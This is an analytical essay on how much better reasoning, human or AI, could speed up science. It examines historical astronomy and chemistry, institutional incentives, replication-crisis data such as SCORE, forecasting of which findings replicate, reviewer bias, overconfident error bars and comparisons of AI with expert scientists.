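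In 1543, the data gave astronomers little reason to choose Copernicus's theory over its rivals. Yet they didn't wait until 1838, when the shift of a star was first measured. More than a century earlier, Kepler had found simpler and more accurate laws for the orbits, and Newton had explained the planets, falling objects and the tides with one theory. Patel accepts that scientists often get ahead of the decisive test, and says nobody understands their judgement well enough to train a machine on it. That may be a problem for one method of training AI, but it also means that good judgement partly made up for missing evidence, as believers in large headroom would expect.

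Judgement sometimes fails, though, because the same reasoning can be right in one case and wrong in another. In 1846 the French astronomer Urbain Le Verrier attributed an irregularity in the orbit of Uranus to an unseen planet, and observers found Neptune almost exactly where he predicted. Astronomers tried the same explanation for Mercury and looked for a planet they called Vulcan, which doesn't exist. Patel and Nielsen think nobody could have known beforehand that the explanation would be right for Uranus and wrong for Mercury. They conclude that scientists have to keep many research programmes going at once, and Patel adds that some scientists need to be unreasonably stubborn about their own. A better reasoner might divide its effort among the programmes more sensibly, but it would still have to spend some of that effort on programmes that fail.

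Chemistry provides a more mixed case. In 1815 William Prout suggested that every atom weighs a whole number of times as much as a hydrogen atom. Most elements came close, but chlorine came out at 35.5, and more careful measurements, which gave 35.46, did not remove the discrepancy. Scientists took almost a century to realise that chlorine is a mixture of isotopes, atoms with different weights but the same chemistry, which chemical purification could not separate. Missing evidence did limit chemists here. Still, in 1901 the physicist Robert Strutt calculated that the chance of the known weights falling so near whole numbers by coincidence was no more than one in a thousand. His calculation needed no new experiment, and although it could not reveal isotopes, it gave chemists a good reason to keep looking for an explanation.

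### The toll booth

Some critics think neither evidence nor reasoning is the main constraint. In *Could AI slow science?* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare the push for faster research to adding lanes to a highway when a toll booth is causing the jam. They point out that the number of papers published per year grew 500-fold between 1900 and 2015, while progress by any available measure stayed constant or slowed. In one survey, scientists judged Nobel-winning discoveries from recent decades to be about as important as those from much earlier ones, despite the huge growth in funding and staff. The share of Nobel-winning work that was less than 20 years old when it won fell from 90 per cent in 1970 to 50 per cent in 2015.

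Narayanan and Kapoor accept that each of these measures has flaws. The falling share of Nobel Prizes that go to recent work could mean that discoveries have become rarer, or only that committees take longer to recognise them. A popular citation-based measure of "disruptive" papers doesn't count AlphaFold as disruptive, although the makers of this protein-structure program won a Nobel Prize.

They think the growth in papers may itself slow progress. Researchers can read only a limited number, so when more appear, they rely on famous ones and miss new ideas. Universities reward researchers for publishing a lot because papers are easier to count than progress. That makes safe projects better for a career than risky ones. AI could make both problems worse by making papers easier to produce. It could also add errors that few people check for. Even before generative AI, misused machine learning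 had led to errors in over 600 papers across 30 fields.

They also worry that AI will keep scientists using wrong theories by making those theories predict better, as epicycles did for Ptolemy's system. *Designing AI for Disruptive Science*, from Asimov Press, calls this danger "hypernormal science", in which prediction within existing theories keeps improving while scientists become less able to ask new kinds of questions.

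This case depends partly on rejecting a simpler explanation, that science has slowed because scientists have already made the easy discoveries. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that new fields such as genetics and computer science keep opening up, each with easy discoveries of its own. That is true, but their own evidence suggests it isn't enough to rule out the simpler explanation. They cite the economist Nicholas Bloom and his colleagues, who found that output per researcher has been falling in semiconductors as well as in medicine and agriculture. Much semiconductor research takes place in companies, which have strong reasons to make better chips and little reason to count papers. Harder problems can probably explain the decline there, which academic incentives can't.

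In *AI won't fix a broken system* (2026), the neuroscientist and journalist Tim Requarth gives some idea of how much institutions hold back research. About 19 per cent of applications to UKRI, Britain's main public research funder, succeed. A former official at the National Institutes of Health estimates that American scientists spend roughly 45 per cent of their time on administration. If so, abolishing all of it would give them about 80 per cent more time for research. Institutions' effect on which projects scientists choose may matter more. In a 2015 survey of American scientists, 69 per cent said that projects expected to give quick results had too much influence on the direction of research.

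In *AI for Scientific Discovery is a Social Problem*, Channing and Ghosh (2025) look at what stops scientists from using AI well. Universities give little credit for building datasets, although a good dataset can stay useful for decades and most models are soon obsolete. Researchers also store their data in incompatible formats that somebody then has to reconcile. One team took 329.5 hours over six months to harmonise nine files from a cancer imaging archive, and found only 41 fields that at least three of the files shared.

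Some of Channing and Ghosh's examples don't fit their claim that the main barriers are social. They note that a typical cancer genomics study may measure 10,000 genes in only 100 patients. Even if none of the genes mattered, testing each at the usual 5 per cent threshold would flag about 500 of them. Sharing data would help if other laboratories had studied more patients, but otherwise the problem is a shortage of evidence. A machine could, however, take over the work on the imaging files if the owners of the data allowed it.

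### What happens when scientists use AI

If institutions turn better tools into more papers rather than more progress, scientists who already use AI should show signs of it. Hao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists’ impact but contract science’s focus*, looked for such signs in 41.3 million papers from 1980 to 2025 in six natural sciences. They trained a language model to recognise AI use from titles and abstracts, and it identified about 311,000 papers, or 0.75 per cent. Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers as those who didn't, received 4.84 times as many citations and became project leaders 1.37 years earlier.

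To compare the range of topics, the researchers represented each paper's title and abstract as a point in a 768-dimensional space, where papers on similar subjects lie close together. They then measured the distance from the centre of each sample of papers to its farthest paper. This distance was 4.63 per cent shorter for AI papers than for other papers. Papers that cited the same AI paper were also 22 per cent less likely to cite one another, so they looked less like a community building on shared work. AI use seemed to concentrate where data were plentiful. A topic's funding and earlier impact made almost no difference.

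The gains to individuals may partly reflect which scientists adopt AI. The gains persisted when Hao and colleagues compared scientists with similar early careers, but the researchers say they cannot fully establish cause and effect. The study found that papers using AI covered a narrower range of topics than papers that didn't, but so few papers use AI that science as a whole could still be covering as many topics as ever. Papers that share a method also share vocabulary, which could account for some of the 4.63 per cent narrowing. Many of the AI papers used older tools such as support vector machines, which find patterns in data but have no part in choosing the research question. The study is better evidence of how scientists use tools under present incentives than of what a better reasoner would do.

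Other research points the other way. Hill and Stein (2026), in *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, found that after AlphaFold's release, basic research on proteins with no previously known structure rose by 15 to 40 per cent relative to proteins that already had one. Early drug development had not shown a similar rise. *Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (2026) links AI use to greater novelty and more citations, though the size of the benefit depended on how researchers used it. One explanation for the conflict is that most AI methods need plentiful data and so draw researchers to well-studied subjects, while AlphaFold supplied information where it had been missing.

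### Could better reasoners fix the institutions?

People designed the institutions of science, so a better reasoner might design better ones. Channing and Ghosh describe a successful design, the CASP contest, which gave researchers a shared problem in protein structure prediction and a consistent way to score their answers. They credit it with mobilising the field and preparing the way for AlphaFold.

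Some of the obstacles might disappear without any reform. When too many papers are published, human readers don't have time to read them all, so they fall back on famous papers and overlook new ideas. A machine that read everything would not have to do this. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves mention projects that use AI to find errors in published research, though they think journals and funders would have to reward such work before it made much difference.

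But a good design is no use unless people adopt it. Scientists have complained for decades about judging researchers by how many papers they publish. If one university stopped on its own, its young researchers would be at a disadvantage when they applied for jobs elsewhere, so each university waits for the others. Understanding the problem doesn't solve it, and the people who would have to agree to a reform often did well under the old rules.

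The reply is stronger where one organisation controls the whole process. An AI company can run an experiment on its own computers without asking a journal or a grant committee, so the institutional shortfall probably limits AI R&D less than it limits medicine.

### Where the three views disagree

All three camps accept that inference has a limit and that better reasoning would help to some extent. Their real disagreements are narrower:

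- **Unused evidence.** Yudkowsky expects existing data to contain the answers to many open questions. People who stress experiments expect most of those questions to need new observations.
- **Better experiments.** A reasoner limited to the experiments scientists already run would soon reach a floor like the one for coin flips. The dispute is over how often a far more informative experiment is available at a similar cost, and whether anyone could recognise it without years of experience in the field.
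- **Early judgement of theories.** If good reasoners can tell which theories are promising before the decisive test, they can avoid many dead ends. If Patel is right that this is almost impossible, they will have to pursue many programmes for decades, as people do.
- **The cause of the slowdown.** Narayanan and Kapoor mostly blame the way science is organised. If discoveries are simply getting harder, reform would recover less than they hope, and a better reasoner would face the harder problems too.
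- **Whether individual gains add up.** On the institutional view, a thousand better reasoners who compete for the same grants and citations could leave science little better off. Believers in large headroom expect them to change the rules or work outside them.

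## How much unreliable research could a better reasoner have avoided?

Many published findings do not appear again when another team repeats the study. If careful readers could have identified those findings in advance, scientists are failing to use what people already know, and a better reasoner could have avoided much of the wasted work. If nobody could have identified them without repeating the study, the main problem is a lack of evidence.

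### How false findings get into print

Researchers in psychology and medicine usually call a result statistically significant if chance alone would produce one at least as strong less than 5 per cent of the time. About one in twenty tests of a false hypothesis will therefore come out positive. This doesn't mean that a significant result has a 95 per cent chance of being true.

A study's *statistical power* is its chance of reaching significance when the effect is real. Larger samples and larger effects both raise it. The undersized drug trial with 200 patients per group, for example, had power of about 18 per cent.

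Suppose researchers test 1,000 hypotheses, of which 100 are true. About 45 of the 900 false ones will pass the 5 per cent threshold by chance. If the studies have a power of 35 per cent, 35 of the true ones will pass as well, so only 35 of the 80 positive findings are true, or 44 per cent. With a power of 80 per cent there are 80 true positives and still 45 false ones, and the share rises to 64 per cent. The epidemiologist John Ioannidis (2005), in *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False*, gives the general formula:

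share of positive findings that are true = (power × *R*) ÷ (power × *R* + *α*)

Here *R* is the number of true hypotheses that researchers test for every false one (1/9 in the example), and *α* is the significance threshold.

Readers rarely see negative results, because journals prefer positive findings and many researchers never write up the others. The psychologist Robert Rosenthal called this the "file drawer problem" in 1979. Selective reporting also happens within a single study, when a researcher tries several outcomes or analyses and reports the one that reached significance. Ioannidis accounts for such bias by adding a term for the share of would-be negative results that are reported as positive. If this share is 10 per cent, the studies with 35 per cent power produce about 42 true findings and 131 false ones, so only 24 per cent of the findings are true. Even with 80 per cent power,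 only 39 per cent are true.

Findings are least reliable when very few of the hypotheses being tested are true. Ioannidis imagines a search through 100,000 gene variants, ten of which affect the risk of schizophrenia. A link that barely reaches significance then has about a 0.12 per cent chance of being real. Moonesinghe, Khoury and Janssens (2007), in *Most Published Research Findings Are False—But a Little Replication Goes a Long Way*, cite a survey of early genetics research in which only six of 166 reported links between genes and common diseases, each studied at least three times, replicated consistently. Geneticists have since fixed much of this by lowering their significance threshold to 5 in 100 million and pooling their samples. Better reasoning led them to the stricter threshold, which would have been useless without the extra data.

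Goodman and Greenland (2007), in *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False: Problems in the Analysis*, agree that more claims are false than many people suspect, but object that Ioannidis's argument is partly circular because his model hardly allows any study to provide strong evidence. Ioannidis (2007) replied that his equations work with any threshold, and that the chance of a finding being true ranges from 0.1 to 85 per cent in his examples. The formula is not really in dispute, but it isn't enough to work out how many findings are false, because nobody knows what share of hypotheses is true in most fields.

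### What happened when teams repeated the studies

The Open Science Collaboration repeated 100 studies from three psychology journals (*Estimating the reproducibility of psychological science*, 2015). A team led by the economist Colin Camerer then repeated 21 social science experiments from *Nature* and *Science*, two of the most prestigious journals (Center for Open Science, *Do Social Science Research Findings Published in Nature and Science Replicate*).

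The largest recent effort is SCORE, a programme on the credibility of social and behavioural research funded by DARPA, the American military research agency. For SCORE, Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*, tested 274 claims from 164 papers. *Estimating the replicability of Brazilian biomedical science* (Brazilian Reproducibility Initiative, 2026) reports on 56 laboratories that repeated Brazilian experiments on cells and rodents, and compares the results with those of an earlier project on cancer biology.

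| Project | Sample | Significant in the same direction | Size of effects in the replications |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychology, 2015 | 100 studies | 36% | About half the original |
| *Nature* and *Science*, 2018 | 21 experiments | 62% | About half the original |
| Cancer biology, 2021 | Positive results from highly cited papers | 39% | 85% smaller |
| SCORE, 2026 | 164 papers | 49% | Median correlation of 0.10, down from 0.25 |
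| Brazil, 2026 | 45 experiments | 20% | 90% smaller |

These rates depend heavily on the definition of success. Tyner and colleagues applied 13 criteria to their results and got rates from 28.6 to 74.8 per cent. The highest came from pooling each replication with the original study, which counts the original result as evidence for itself. The lowest came from checking whether the original effect lay within the replication's margin of error. The Brazilian rates ranged from 20 to 44 per cent across five criteria.

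Some papers failed a much easier test, in which another researcher repeats the same analysis on the same data. According to the Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026), SCORE researchers tried this for 143 papers and got approximately the same result for 74 per cent and precisely the same for 54 per cent. When the original authors had shared both data and code, the figures were 91 and 77 per cent. The failures among those papers are probably the clearest case of avoidable error, because checking them takes no new observations. But the data were available for only 24 per cent of the 600 papers SCORE examined, so nobody outside the original team could have checked most of them.

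### Why the findings failed

A replication rate alone doesn't show why findings fail to replicate. In the example with 1,000 hypotheses, 44 per cent of findings are true if power is 35 per cent and there is no bias, and 48 per cent are true if power is 80 per cent and bias is 5 per cent. Both figures are close to SCORE's 49 per cent, but larger samples would fix the low power and do little about the bias.

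Other evidence points to selective reporting. Tyner and colleagues estimate that about 90 per cent of the outcomes in a sample of 200 papers were significant. Even if every hypothesis had been true, studies with 80 per cent power would have got significant results only 80 per cent of the time. If the studies had reached 90 per cent by having higher power and testing almost only true hypotheses, far more than half of the findings should have replicated. Researchers or journals must have left out many negative results.

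Selective reporting doesn't explain all the failed replications. In 16 of the 164 papers, the replication found a significant effect in the opposite direction. If the roughly 83 papers that failed to replicate had all reported nonexistent effects, chance would have produced only about two such reversals. Some of these effects probably depend on circumstances neither team understood, or one of the two studies had a flaw that more participants could not remove.

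Some of the unreliability in laboratory biology has technical causes. The Brazilian teams didn't know the original results and had no reason to want a particular answer, yet teams that repeated the same experiment often got different results. They departed from the written plan in 95 per cent of replications, often because cells or animals did not behave as expected. In eLife's *How replicable is biomedical science in Brazil?*, the organisers say that debates in psychology had led them to expect flexible analysis and publication bias to be the causes, but they came to think that complex methods were also responsible. Better reasoning would help less with technical problems, though it might produce clearer instructions and more pilot experiments. The original results still differed from the replications more than the replications differed from one another, so the published papers also had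 other problems.

### Could researchers tell in advance?

Before several of these projects reported their results, researchers forecast which findings would replicate. Some used prediction markets, where they traded contracts that paid out if a finding replicated. A price of 70 cents for a contract that pays a dollar implies a 70 per cent chance of replication. Traders predicted the results of Camerer's 21 replications very accurately.

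Later forecasts have been less impressive. *Large-scale human predictions of the replicability of published social and behavioural science papers* (Mody and colleagues, 2026) collected forecasts for 3,000 papers and checked them against 37 replications. Markets were right about 73 per cent of the time, and groups who discussed each claim about 68 per cent. With only 37 replications, luck could easily have shifted either figure by ten points. *Using prediction markets and forecasting surveys to predict 28 replication outcomes* (Chandrashekar, Viganola and colleagues, 2026) found a correlation of 0.43 between market prices and results. The correlation for a simple survey was 0.26, which could be due to chance.

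Brazilian researchers were too optimistic about how many experiments would replicate, but their forecasts still correlated at 0.46 with the strength of the evidence that the replications found. In psychology, even laypeople do better than chance at predicting which findings will replicate, so at least some of the warning signs can't require much expertise to spot.

These forecasts let us roughly estimate how much unreliable research people could have screened out with what they knew. Suppose that 49 of every 100 papers would replicate, and that editors have forecasts that are right 73 per cent of the time for reliable and unreliable papers alike. If the editors turn down every paper forecast not to replicate, they screen out 37 of the 51 unreliable papers but also 13 of the 49 reliable ones. About 72 per cent of the papers they accept would replicate.

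This estimate may overstate what the original editors could have caught, because many forecasters worked after earlier projects had revealed which kinds of finding tend to fail. But it may understate what a better reasoner could catch, who could notice signs the forecasters missed in the same papers. Rejecting a finished paper also doesn't recover the money spent on the study. To save that money, somebody has to notice the weakness in the plan, which is possible when the sample is obviously too small or the hypothesis is far-fetched, but not when the problem arises in the analysis.

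Even good forecasts are a poor substitute for data. When a finding is as likely to replicate as not, there is 1 bit of uncertainty about the result, and a forecast that is right 73 per cent of the time removes only about 0.16 bits of it. Chandrashekar and colleagues conclude that running the replication provides far more information than forecasting it.

Researchers can make room for many of those replications by running fewer new studies. Raising power from 35 to 80 per cent takes about 3.2 times as many participants. Researchers with enough participants for 1,000 studies at 35 per cent power could instead run about 800 such studies and repeat the 64 positive findings at 80 per cent power. About 22 true findings and two false ones would replicate, compared with 35 true and 45 false findings from the original 1,000 studies. Researchers would lose some real discoveries, but nearly all the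 remaining findings would be true. This plan needs no new instruments or unusual insight, so it is good evidence that the same resources could produce much more reliable science.

### Why researchers keep running weak studies

The psychologist Jacob Cohen drew attention to the problem of low statistical power in 1962, and others have repeated his warning ever since. *The natural selection of bad science* (Smaldino and McElreath, 2016) gathered 44 reviews of the power of studies in the social and behavioural sciences, covering 1960 to 2011. Average power to detect a small effect was 24 per cent, and it did not improve over that period.

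Researchers have a career incentive to run weak studies, because these produce more papers from the same number of participants. The participants needed for 1,000 studies at 35 per cent power would be enough for only about 316 at 80 per cent. The smaller studies would yield 80 positive findings and the larger ones about 40. In *Current Incentives for Scientists Lead to Underpowered Studies with Erroneous Conclusions*, Higginson and Munafò (2016) calculated that researchers would best advance their careers by running studies with only 10 to 40 per cent power, and that half of the resulting papers would reach wrong conclusions. A better reasoner who cared mainly about their career would also run weak studies, and might use this strategy more effectively.

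Smaldino and McElreath argue that weak methods can spread even if nobody calculates like this. In their model, 100 laboratories test new hypotheses, of which one in ten is true. Each laboratory starts with 80 per cent power and a 5 per cent false positive rate, and can publish new findings only if they are positive. Laboratories that put in less effort run more studies but get more false positives. At each step, an old laboratory closes and a laboratory with a strong publication record founds a new one, which copies the founder's methods with small random changes.

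Nobody in the model cheats, but effort falls to the minimum and the false-positive rate rises to 67 per cent. By the model's formulas, the share of new findings that are false then increases from 36 to 88 per cent. A laboratory that makes the minimum effort publishes almost nine times as many new findings as one that keeps the original standards.

Smaldino and McElreath then let laboratories in the model repeat one another's work, and penalized the original laboratory for a failed replication by 100 times what it gained from publishing the finding. Effort fell more slowly but still reached its minimum, even when half of all studies were replications. In *Replication of the natural selection of bad science* (2023), Kohrt, Smaldino and colleagues rebuilt the model independently and found a coding error in the original. In the corrected version, laboratories turn almost entirely to replication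 for a while, but they do it carelessly and later give it up, and effort continues to decline as before.

The model shows that incentives could be enough to cause the problem, but it doesn't establish that they did. It predicts that methods will get worse, but the statistical power of real studies stayed flat. Scientists may care more about being right than the model assumes, or their methods may already have been near the worst that reviewers would accept.

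The model also assumes that the people who reward laboratories can't tell careful work from careless work. The forecasts suggest that people often can, at least roughly. If hiring committees acted on such judgements, careless laboratories would lose some of their advantage, so better reasoning might help most among the people who evaluate research. At present even completed replications have little influence. After a paper fails to replicate, only 3 per cent of articles citing it mention the failure, as Narayanan and Kapoor note in *Scientists should use AI as a tool, not an oracle*.

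### How much failure is worth avoiding?

A better reasoner would not try to make every finding replicate. If half of the 1,000 hypotheses were true instead of a tenth, 88 per cent of the positive findings would be true, even with 35 per cent power. But the simplest way for a field to reach that rate is to test what everyone already believes, which would teach it very little. A drug with a 10 per cent chance of curing a serious disease is well worth a trial. Tyner and colleagues say that nobody knows the best replication rate, and that it may be lower for early discovery than for findings that will guide policy. They think the real problem is overconfidence. A researcher who reports that a surprising result has a 40 per cent chance of being right has made no mistake if it later fails to replicate.

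A replication can also fail when the effect is real. Half of the SCORE replications had at least a 99.6 per cent chance of detecting an effect as large as the original. But published effects tend to be too large, because a weak study reaches significance only when chance makes the effect look larger than it is. If the true effect is half the published size, a replication with a 99.6 per cent chance of detecting the published effect has only about a 64 per cent chance of detecting the true one. Some of the replications therefore probably missed real effects that the original papers overstated. A better reasoner would have lowered the estimates of these effects without dismissing them.

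A finding that replicates can still be false, because both studies can share the same faulty measure. In *Stop Treating Metascientific Heuristics as Quality Filters in AI Review* (2026), the computer scientist Jessica Hullman argues that replicability is too uncertain a sign of truth for AI reviewers to rank papers by it. She expects that if they did, researchers would put their effort into replicability and neglect things that are harder to measure, such as better theory.

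For these reasons, the share of failed replications, about half in SCORE, overstates how much unreliable research a better reasoner should have prevented. It also leaves out some waste, such as true effects that weak studies missed and nobody pursued.

### Can AI pick out unreliable findings?

SCORE also tested three automated systems, and none was consistently good at predicting replication. In *Innovations in machine assessment of replicability*, Rajtmajer, Balaji and colleagues (2026) write that the developers designed them to predict human experts' judgments. The systems matched the general spread of those judgments to a modest degree but failed to distinguish findings that replicated from those that didn't.

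A public contest in 2025 and 2026 produced better results. The organisers scored each team by the average squared gap between its forecast probability and the outcome. Lower scores were better, and always answering 50 per cent would score 0.25. None of the ten teams beat 0.25 in the first round, but the best entry from each of the 15 teams did in the second. *Predicting Replicability Challenge* reports that, given one finding that replicated and one that failed, the typical system in the second round rated the one that replicated higher 66 per cent of the time. The human forecasts that Mody and colleagues collected did so 76 per cent of the time, though on different papers.

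The third round used 41 claims about health behaviour, and only eight of the 15 teams beat 0.25. The Center for Open Science's *Predicting Replicability Challenge Round 3 Results* suggests that the teams had become used to replication rates of 52 to 55 per cent, while only 46 per cent of these claims replicated. The systems could still tell better claims from worse ones, since 61 per cent of the fifth they rated highest replicated, against 29 per cent of the fifth they rated lowest. That would already help a funder decide which findings to check first. People may still add something, since Chakravorti (2026) found in *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability* that markets combining human and AI traders mostly matched or beat markets of AI traders alone.

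AI could also make the file drawer problem worse. Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*, gave 26 language models the background and central puzzle of recent preprints and asked them for hypotheses. They counted null hypotheses, which predict that an expected effect is absent. Human authors proposed these in only 0.8 per cent of papers, and every model proposed them much less often. In 90.6 per cent of the cases where the human authors had proposed one, none of the models did. Bao and colleagues suspect that the models learned this from a literature that already leaves out negative results.

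The finding is about what models propose, so it doesn't show that they would hide negative results. The human rate is also so low that matching it would change little. But if AI systems choose more of the research questions, fewer studies may set out to show that something doesn't work. Across 39 million papers, the share with no null statement rose after ChatGPT's release, though the timing alone doesn't show that AI caused the rise.

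The models seldom rejected bad ideas, which is a more serious weakness for anyone who wants AI to screen research. Scientists gave weak hypotheses low scores, while the AI judges scored nearly everything somewhat above the middle of the scale. The judges included Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek R1, which are well behind the best models of late 2026. The weakness also seems fixable. Bao and colleagues trained a small model on the scientists' ratings, and it predicted the scientists' preferences better than the leading AI judges did, and better than reviewers agree with one another.

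## Do trained scientists reason worse than they could?

Replication rates depend on incentives and technical problems as well as reasoning. To see how well scientists reason, researchers have given them problems with known answers, sent them versions of a paper that differ in only one respect, and compared their error bars with later measurements.

### Faith in small samples

In *Belief in the law of small numbers* (1971), Tversky and Kahneman report asking 84 people at two psychology meetings a series of questions. In one, they asked respondents to imagine that an experiment on 20 people had confirmed their theory, with a result 2.23 standard errors from zero (a standard error is the typical size of the error due to sampling). Respondents then estimated the chance that a second group of ten people would give a significant result by itself. The median answer was 85 per cent.

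A much better answer is 48 per cent. If the first experiment measured the effect exactly right, a group half the size should give an average result of about 1.58 standard errors (2.23 ÷ √2). A significant result in the expected direction requires 1.645, so the second group will fall short slightly more than half the time. Only nine of the 84 answered between 40 and 60 per cent.

In another question, a student finds a surprising effect in 40 animals and then a weaker one, in the same direction, in 20 more. The second result was not statistically significant, but it was about as good as anyone could expect from 20 animals, and it made the original finding more credible. The two groups differed by only about half a standard error, so there was almost certainly nothing to explain, yet the most popular advice, from 30 of the 77 who answered, was to look for an explanation of the difference.

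Tversky and Kahneman did not claim that their survey respondents were typical, and according to a recommendation at Peer Community In, where scientists review research plans, their article gives very few details of its method. But the error they found is large, and it helps explain why psychologists ran such small studies. Some researchers may knowingly run studies with poor odds in order to publish more papers, but those who answered 85 per cent did not know the odds were poor. Tversky and Kahneman proposed calculating a study's power before running it. This takes a few minutes, yet average power did not improve over the next forty years, which suggests that incentives mattered more than the mistaken intuition.

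### Reviewers who dislike the result

Mahoney (1977), in *Publication Prejudices*, tested whether reviewers judge a study by its methods or by its conclusion. He sent an invented paper to 75 reviewers for a behaviourist journal and got 67 reviews back. The paper was about whether rewarding children for an activity makes them lose interest in it once the rewards stop, which behaviourists strongly denied. All the reviewers got the same introduction and methods, but some saw results that supported the behaviourist view, and others saw the same graph with two labels swapped, so that it contradicted that view.

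On a scale from 0 to 6, reviewers gave the methods 4.2 when they liked the result and 2.4 when they didn't. Their average recommendation was 3.2, roughly "accept with revisions", for the welcome result and 1.8 for the unwelcome one. The paper also contained an accidental error, a description of eight children divided into groups of three. Only 3 of the 12 reviewers who saw the welcome result noticed it, compared with 10 of the 14 who saw the unwelcome one.

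Some of this could be good reasoning. A result that contradicts a well-supported theory is more likely to come from a mistake in the study, so it makes sense to look harder for one. But this would not justify giving identical methods such different scores, unless the harsher reviewers had found real faults that the others missed. Chance could also have shifted the averages considerably, because the groups were small and reviewers agreed so little about the methods (a correlation of 0.03, when they had predicted 0.69).

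*Positive-outcome bias in peer review* (European Association of Science Editors, 2010) describes a larger test. Emerson and colleagues sent 210 reviewers for two orthopaedic journals one of two versions of a trial report, which differed only in whether the treatment made a difference. Reviewers of the positive version were more likely to recommend publication (97 against 80 per cent), found fewer errors and rated the methods more highly. This bias favours positive findings rather than the reviewer's own theory. Discover reports that a later field experiment, whose organisers registered their plan in advance, found smaller effects than earlier studies generally had. The bias is probably real, but the early studies may have overestimated it.

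### Error bars that are too narrow

Physicists state how uncertain their measurements are, so later measurements can show whether those estimates were right. In 1912 Robert Millikan measured the charge of the electron with oil drops. His value was off by 0.6 per cent, three times his stated standard deviation, because he used a faulty figure for the viscosity of air. *Assessing Uncertainty in Physical Constants* (Henrion and Fischhoff 2002, a reprint of their 1986 study) describes a more extreme case from particle physics. Six measurements of one quantity before 1973 agreed reasonably well, but later, more accurate ones differed from their average by about seven standard deviations.

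Scientists' error bars are often too narrow. Henrion and Fischhoff counted how often a new measurement fell more than 2.3 standard deviations from an old one. This should have happened about 2 per cent of the time if the old error bars were right, but it happened in roughly 10 to 40 per cent of cases, according to Hammitt and Shlyakhter's *The Expected Value of Information and the Probability of Surprise* (1999).

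Bailey (2016), in *Not Normal*, extended the comparison to 41,000 measurements of 3,200 quantities. Two measurements of the same quantity should differ by more than five times their combined uncertainty in fewer than one in a million comparisons. They did so in 7.8 per cent of comparisons for fundamental constants such as the speed of light, and in 2 per cent for medical research. Physics is still far more precise, because its error bars are usually much smaller, but physicists were no better than medical researchers at judging how wrong they might be.

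Bailey found extreme disagreements most often, at 12 per cent, in studies where many laboratories measured the same sample without knowing the expected answer, so a wish to confirm the accepted value can't be the main cause of such disagreements. Expectations seem to hide errors instead. Physics measurements made close together in time agree better than those made years apart, and between 1935 and 1941 measurements of the speed of light settled on a value 17 kilometres per second below the modern one.

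Part of the problem is a lack of evidence. Physicists at a large European accelerator could hardly have guessed that electric current leaking from a nearby railway was disturbing their magnets. But they could have known that surprises were common without guessing the cause of this one. By Bailey's figures, the error bars on fundamental constants would have to be about 3.7 times as wide for 95 per cent of comparisons to agree, as they should. Anyone could have learned this from old papers. The six national laboratories with the most experience of such comparisons had far fewer extreme disagreements over physical standards such as mass and length, though not in chemical analysis. This suggests that scientists can judge uncertainty better, at least in some fields.

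Wider error bars could help scientists choose what to measure next, though they would not make a measurement more accurate. Someone who is 95 per cent sure of a hypothesis expects a decisive test to provide 0.29 bits of information. If past surprises justify only 75 per cent confidence, they should expect 0.81 bits. Hammitt and Shlyakhter show that overconfidence leads people to undervalue new information in many problems of this kind, though not all.

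### Same data, different answers

An ordinary error bar allows for chance in the sample, but not for the choices a researcher makes during the analysis. To measure how much those choices matter, Silberzahn, Uhlmann and colleagues (2018), in *Many Analysts, One Data Set*, gave 29 teams the same records of football players and referees and asked whether players with dark skin were more likely to get red cards. The teams' estimates ranged from 11 per cent lower odds to 193 per cent higher, with a median of 31 per cent higher. Twenty teams found a statistically significant effect and nine did not. Neither the analysts' expertise, nor their prior beliefs, nor other analysts' ratings of their work explained much of the spread.

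Vague wording explains much of the variation in results. The question could mean whether darker-skinned players get more red cards for any reason, or whether referees treat them differently from otherwise similar players. An analyst answering the second question should adjust for a player's position, since defenders may commit more fouls. Some teams seem to have looked for whatever best predicted red cards, and others deliberately tried unusual methods. When two sociologists later ran hundreds of reasonable analyses of only the question about unequal treatment, the results varied much less.

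Scientists can disagree even when they use the same data to answer precise questions. In 2020 Rotem Botvinik-Nezer and her colleagues gave 70 teams the same brain scans of 108 people and asked them to test nine hypotheses about activity in particular brain regions. No two teams analysed the scans in the same way. For five of the hypotheses, between 21 and 37 per cent of teams reported a significant effect. Most teams' maps of brain activity were similar before they applied a threshold for significance, so much of the disagreement came from turning similar evidence into a yes or no.

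In a third test, published in 2022, Nate Breznau and his colleagues asked 73 teams whether immigration reduces public support for social policies. The teams supported the hypothesis in about 26 per cent of their conclusions, rejected it in 61 per cent, and judged in the rest that the data could not settle it. The researchers recorded every analytic decision they could identify, but more than 95 per cent of the variation in the estimates remained unexplained. Breznau and the economist George Borjas later found that teams who favoured immigration tended to report more favourable effects, so the analysts' opinions probably played some part.

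When a dataset permits several defensible analyses, even an ideal reasoner would be uncertain which one to believe, so these studies do not show that most of the teams reasoned badly. The mistake is to run only one analysis and report its error bar as if it covered all the uncertainty. A better reasoner would first decide exactly what the question means, then run many analyses and report how much the answers vary. This needs no new data, although until recently it took a lot of labour.

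### How well do experts predict results?

A scientist who understands a field should have some idea how an experiment will turn out. In a study published in 2018, Stefano DellaVigna and Devin Pope asked 208 academics to predict how hard people would work at a dull task, pressing two keys in turn, under 15 different incentives. The experts' average forecast correlated at 0.77 with the results and was more accurate than 96 per cent of the individual forecasts. Senior and highly cited academics were no more accurate than the others. Field experiments may be harder to predict. When Katy Milkman and her colleagues tested 54 programmes to make gym members exercise more, outside forecasters could not tell which ones would work best.

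The best-known comparison with AI is BrainBench, which Xiaoliang Luo and his colleagues published in 2024. Each question showed two versions of a recent neuroscience paper's summary, one genuine and one with the results altered, and asked which was genuine. The 171 neuroscientists were right 63 per cent of the time, and those who rated themselves most expert on a question reached only 66 per cent. Language models averaged 81 per cent. Each question starts with 1 bit of uncertainty. Accuracy of 63 per cent removes about 0.05 bits of it, and 81 per cent removes about 0.30.

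The models were small and are now long out of date, and they had learned from literature the neuroscientists could also read. This looks like good evidence that experts have room to improve, with two qualifications. The models were compared with individual experts, and DellaVigna and Pope's results suggest that a group would have done better. Recognising a genuine result is also easier than predicting one before anybody has written it down, and a model might notice that an altered summary reads oddly. Luo's team checked for this by removing the background and methods from the summaries. The models then did much worse, so they were using more than the wording of the results.

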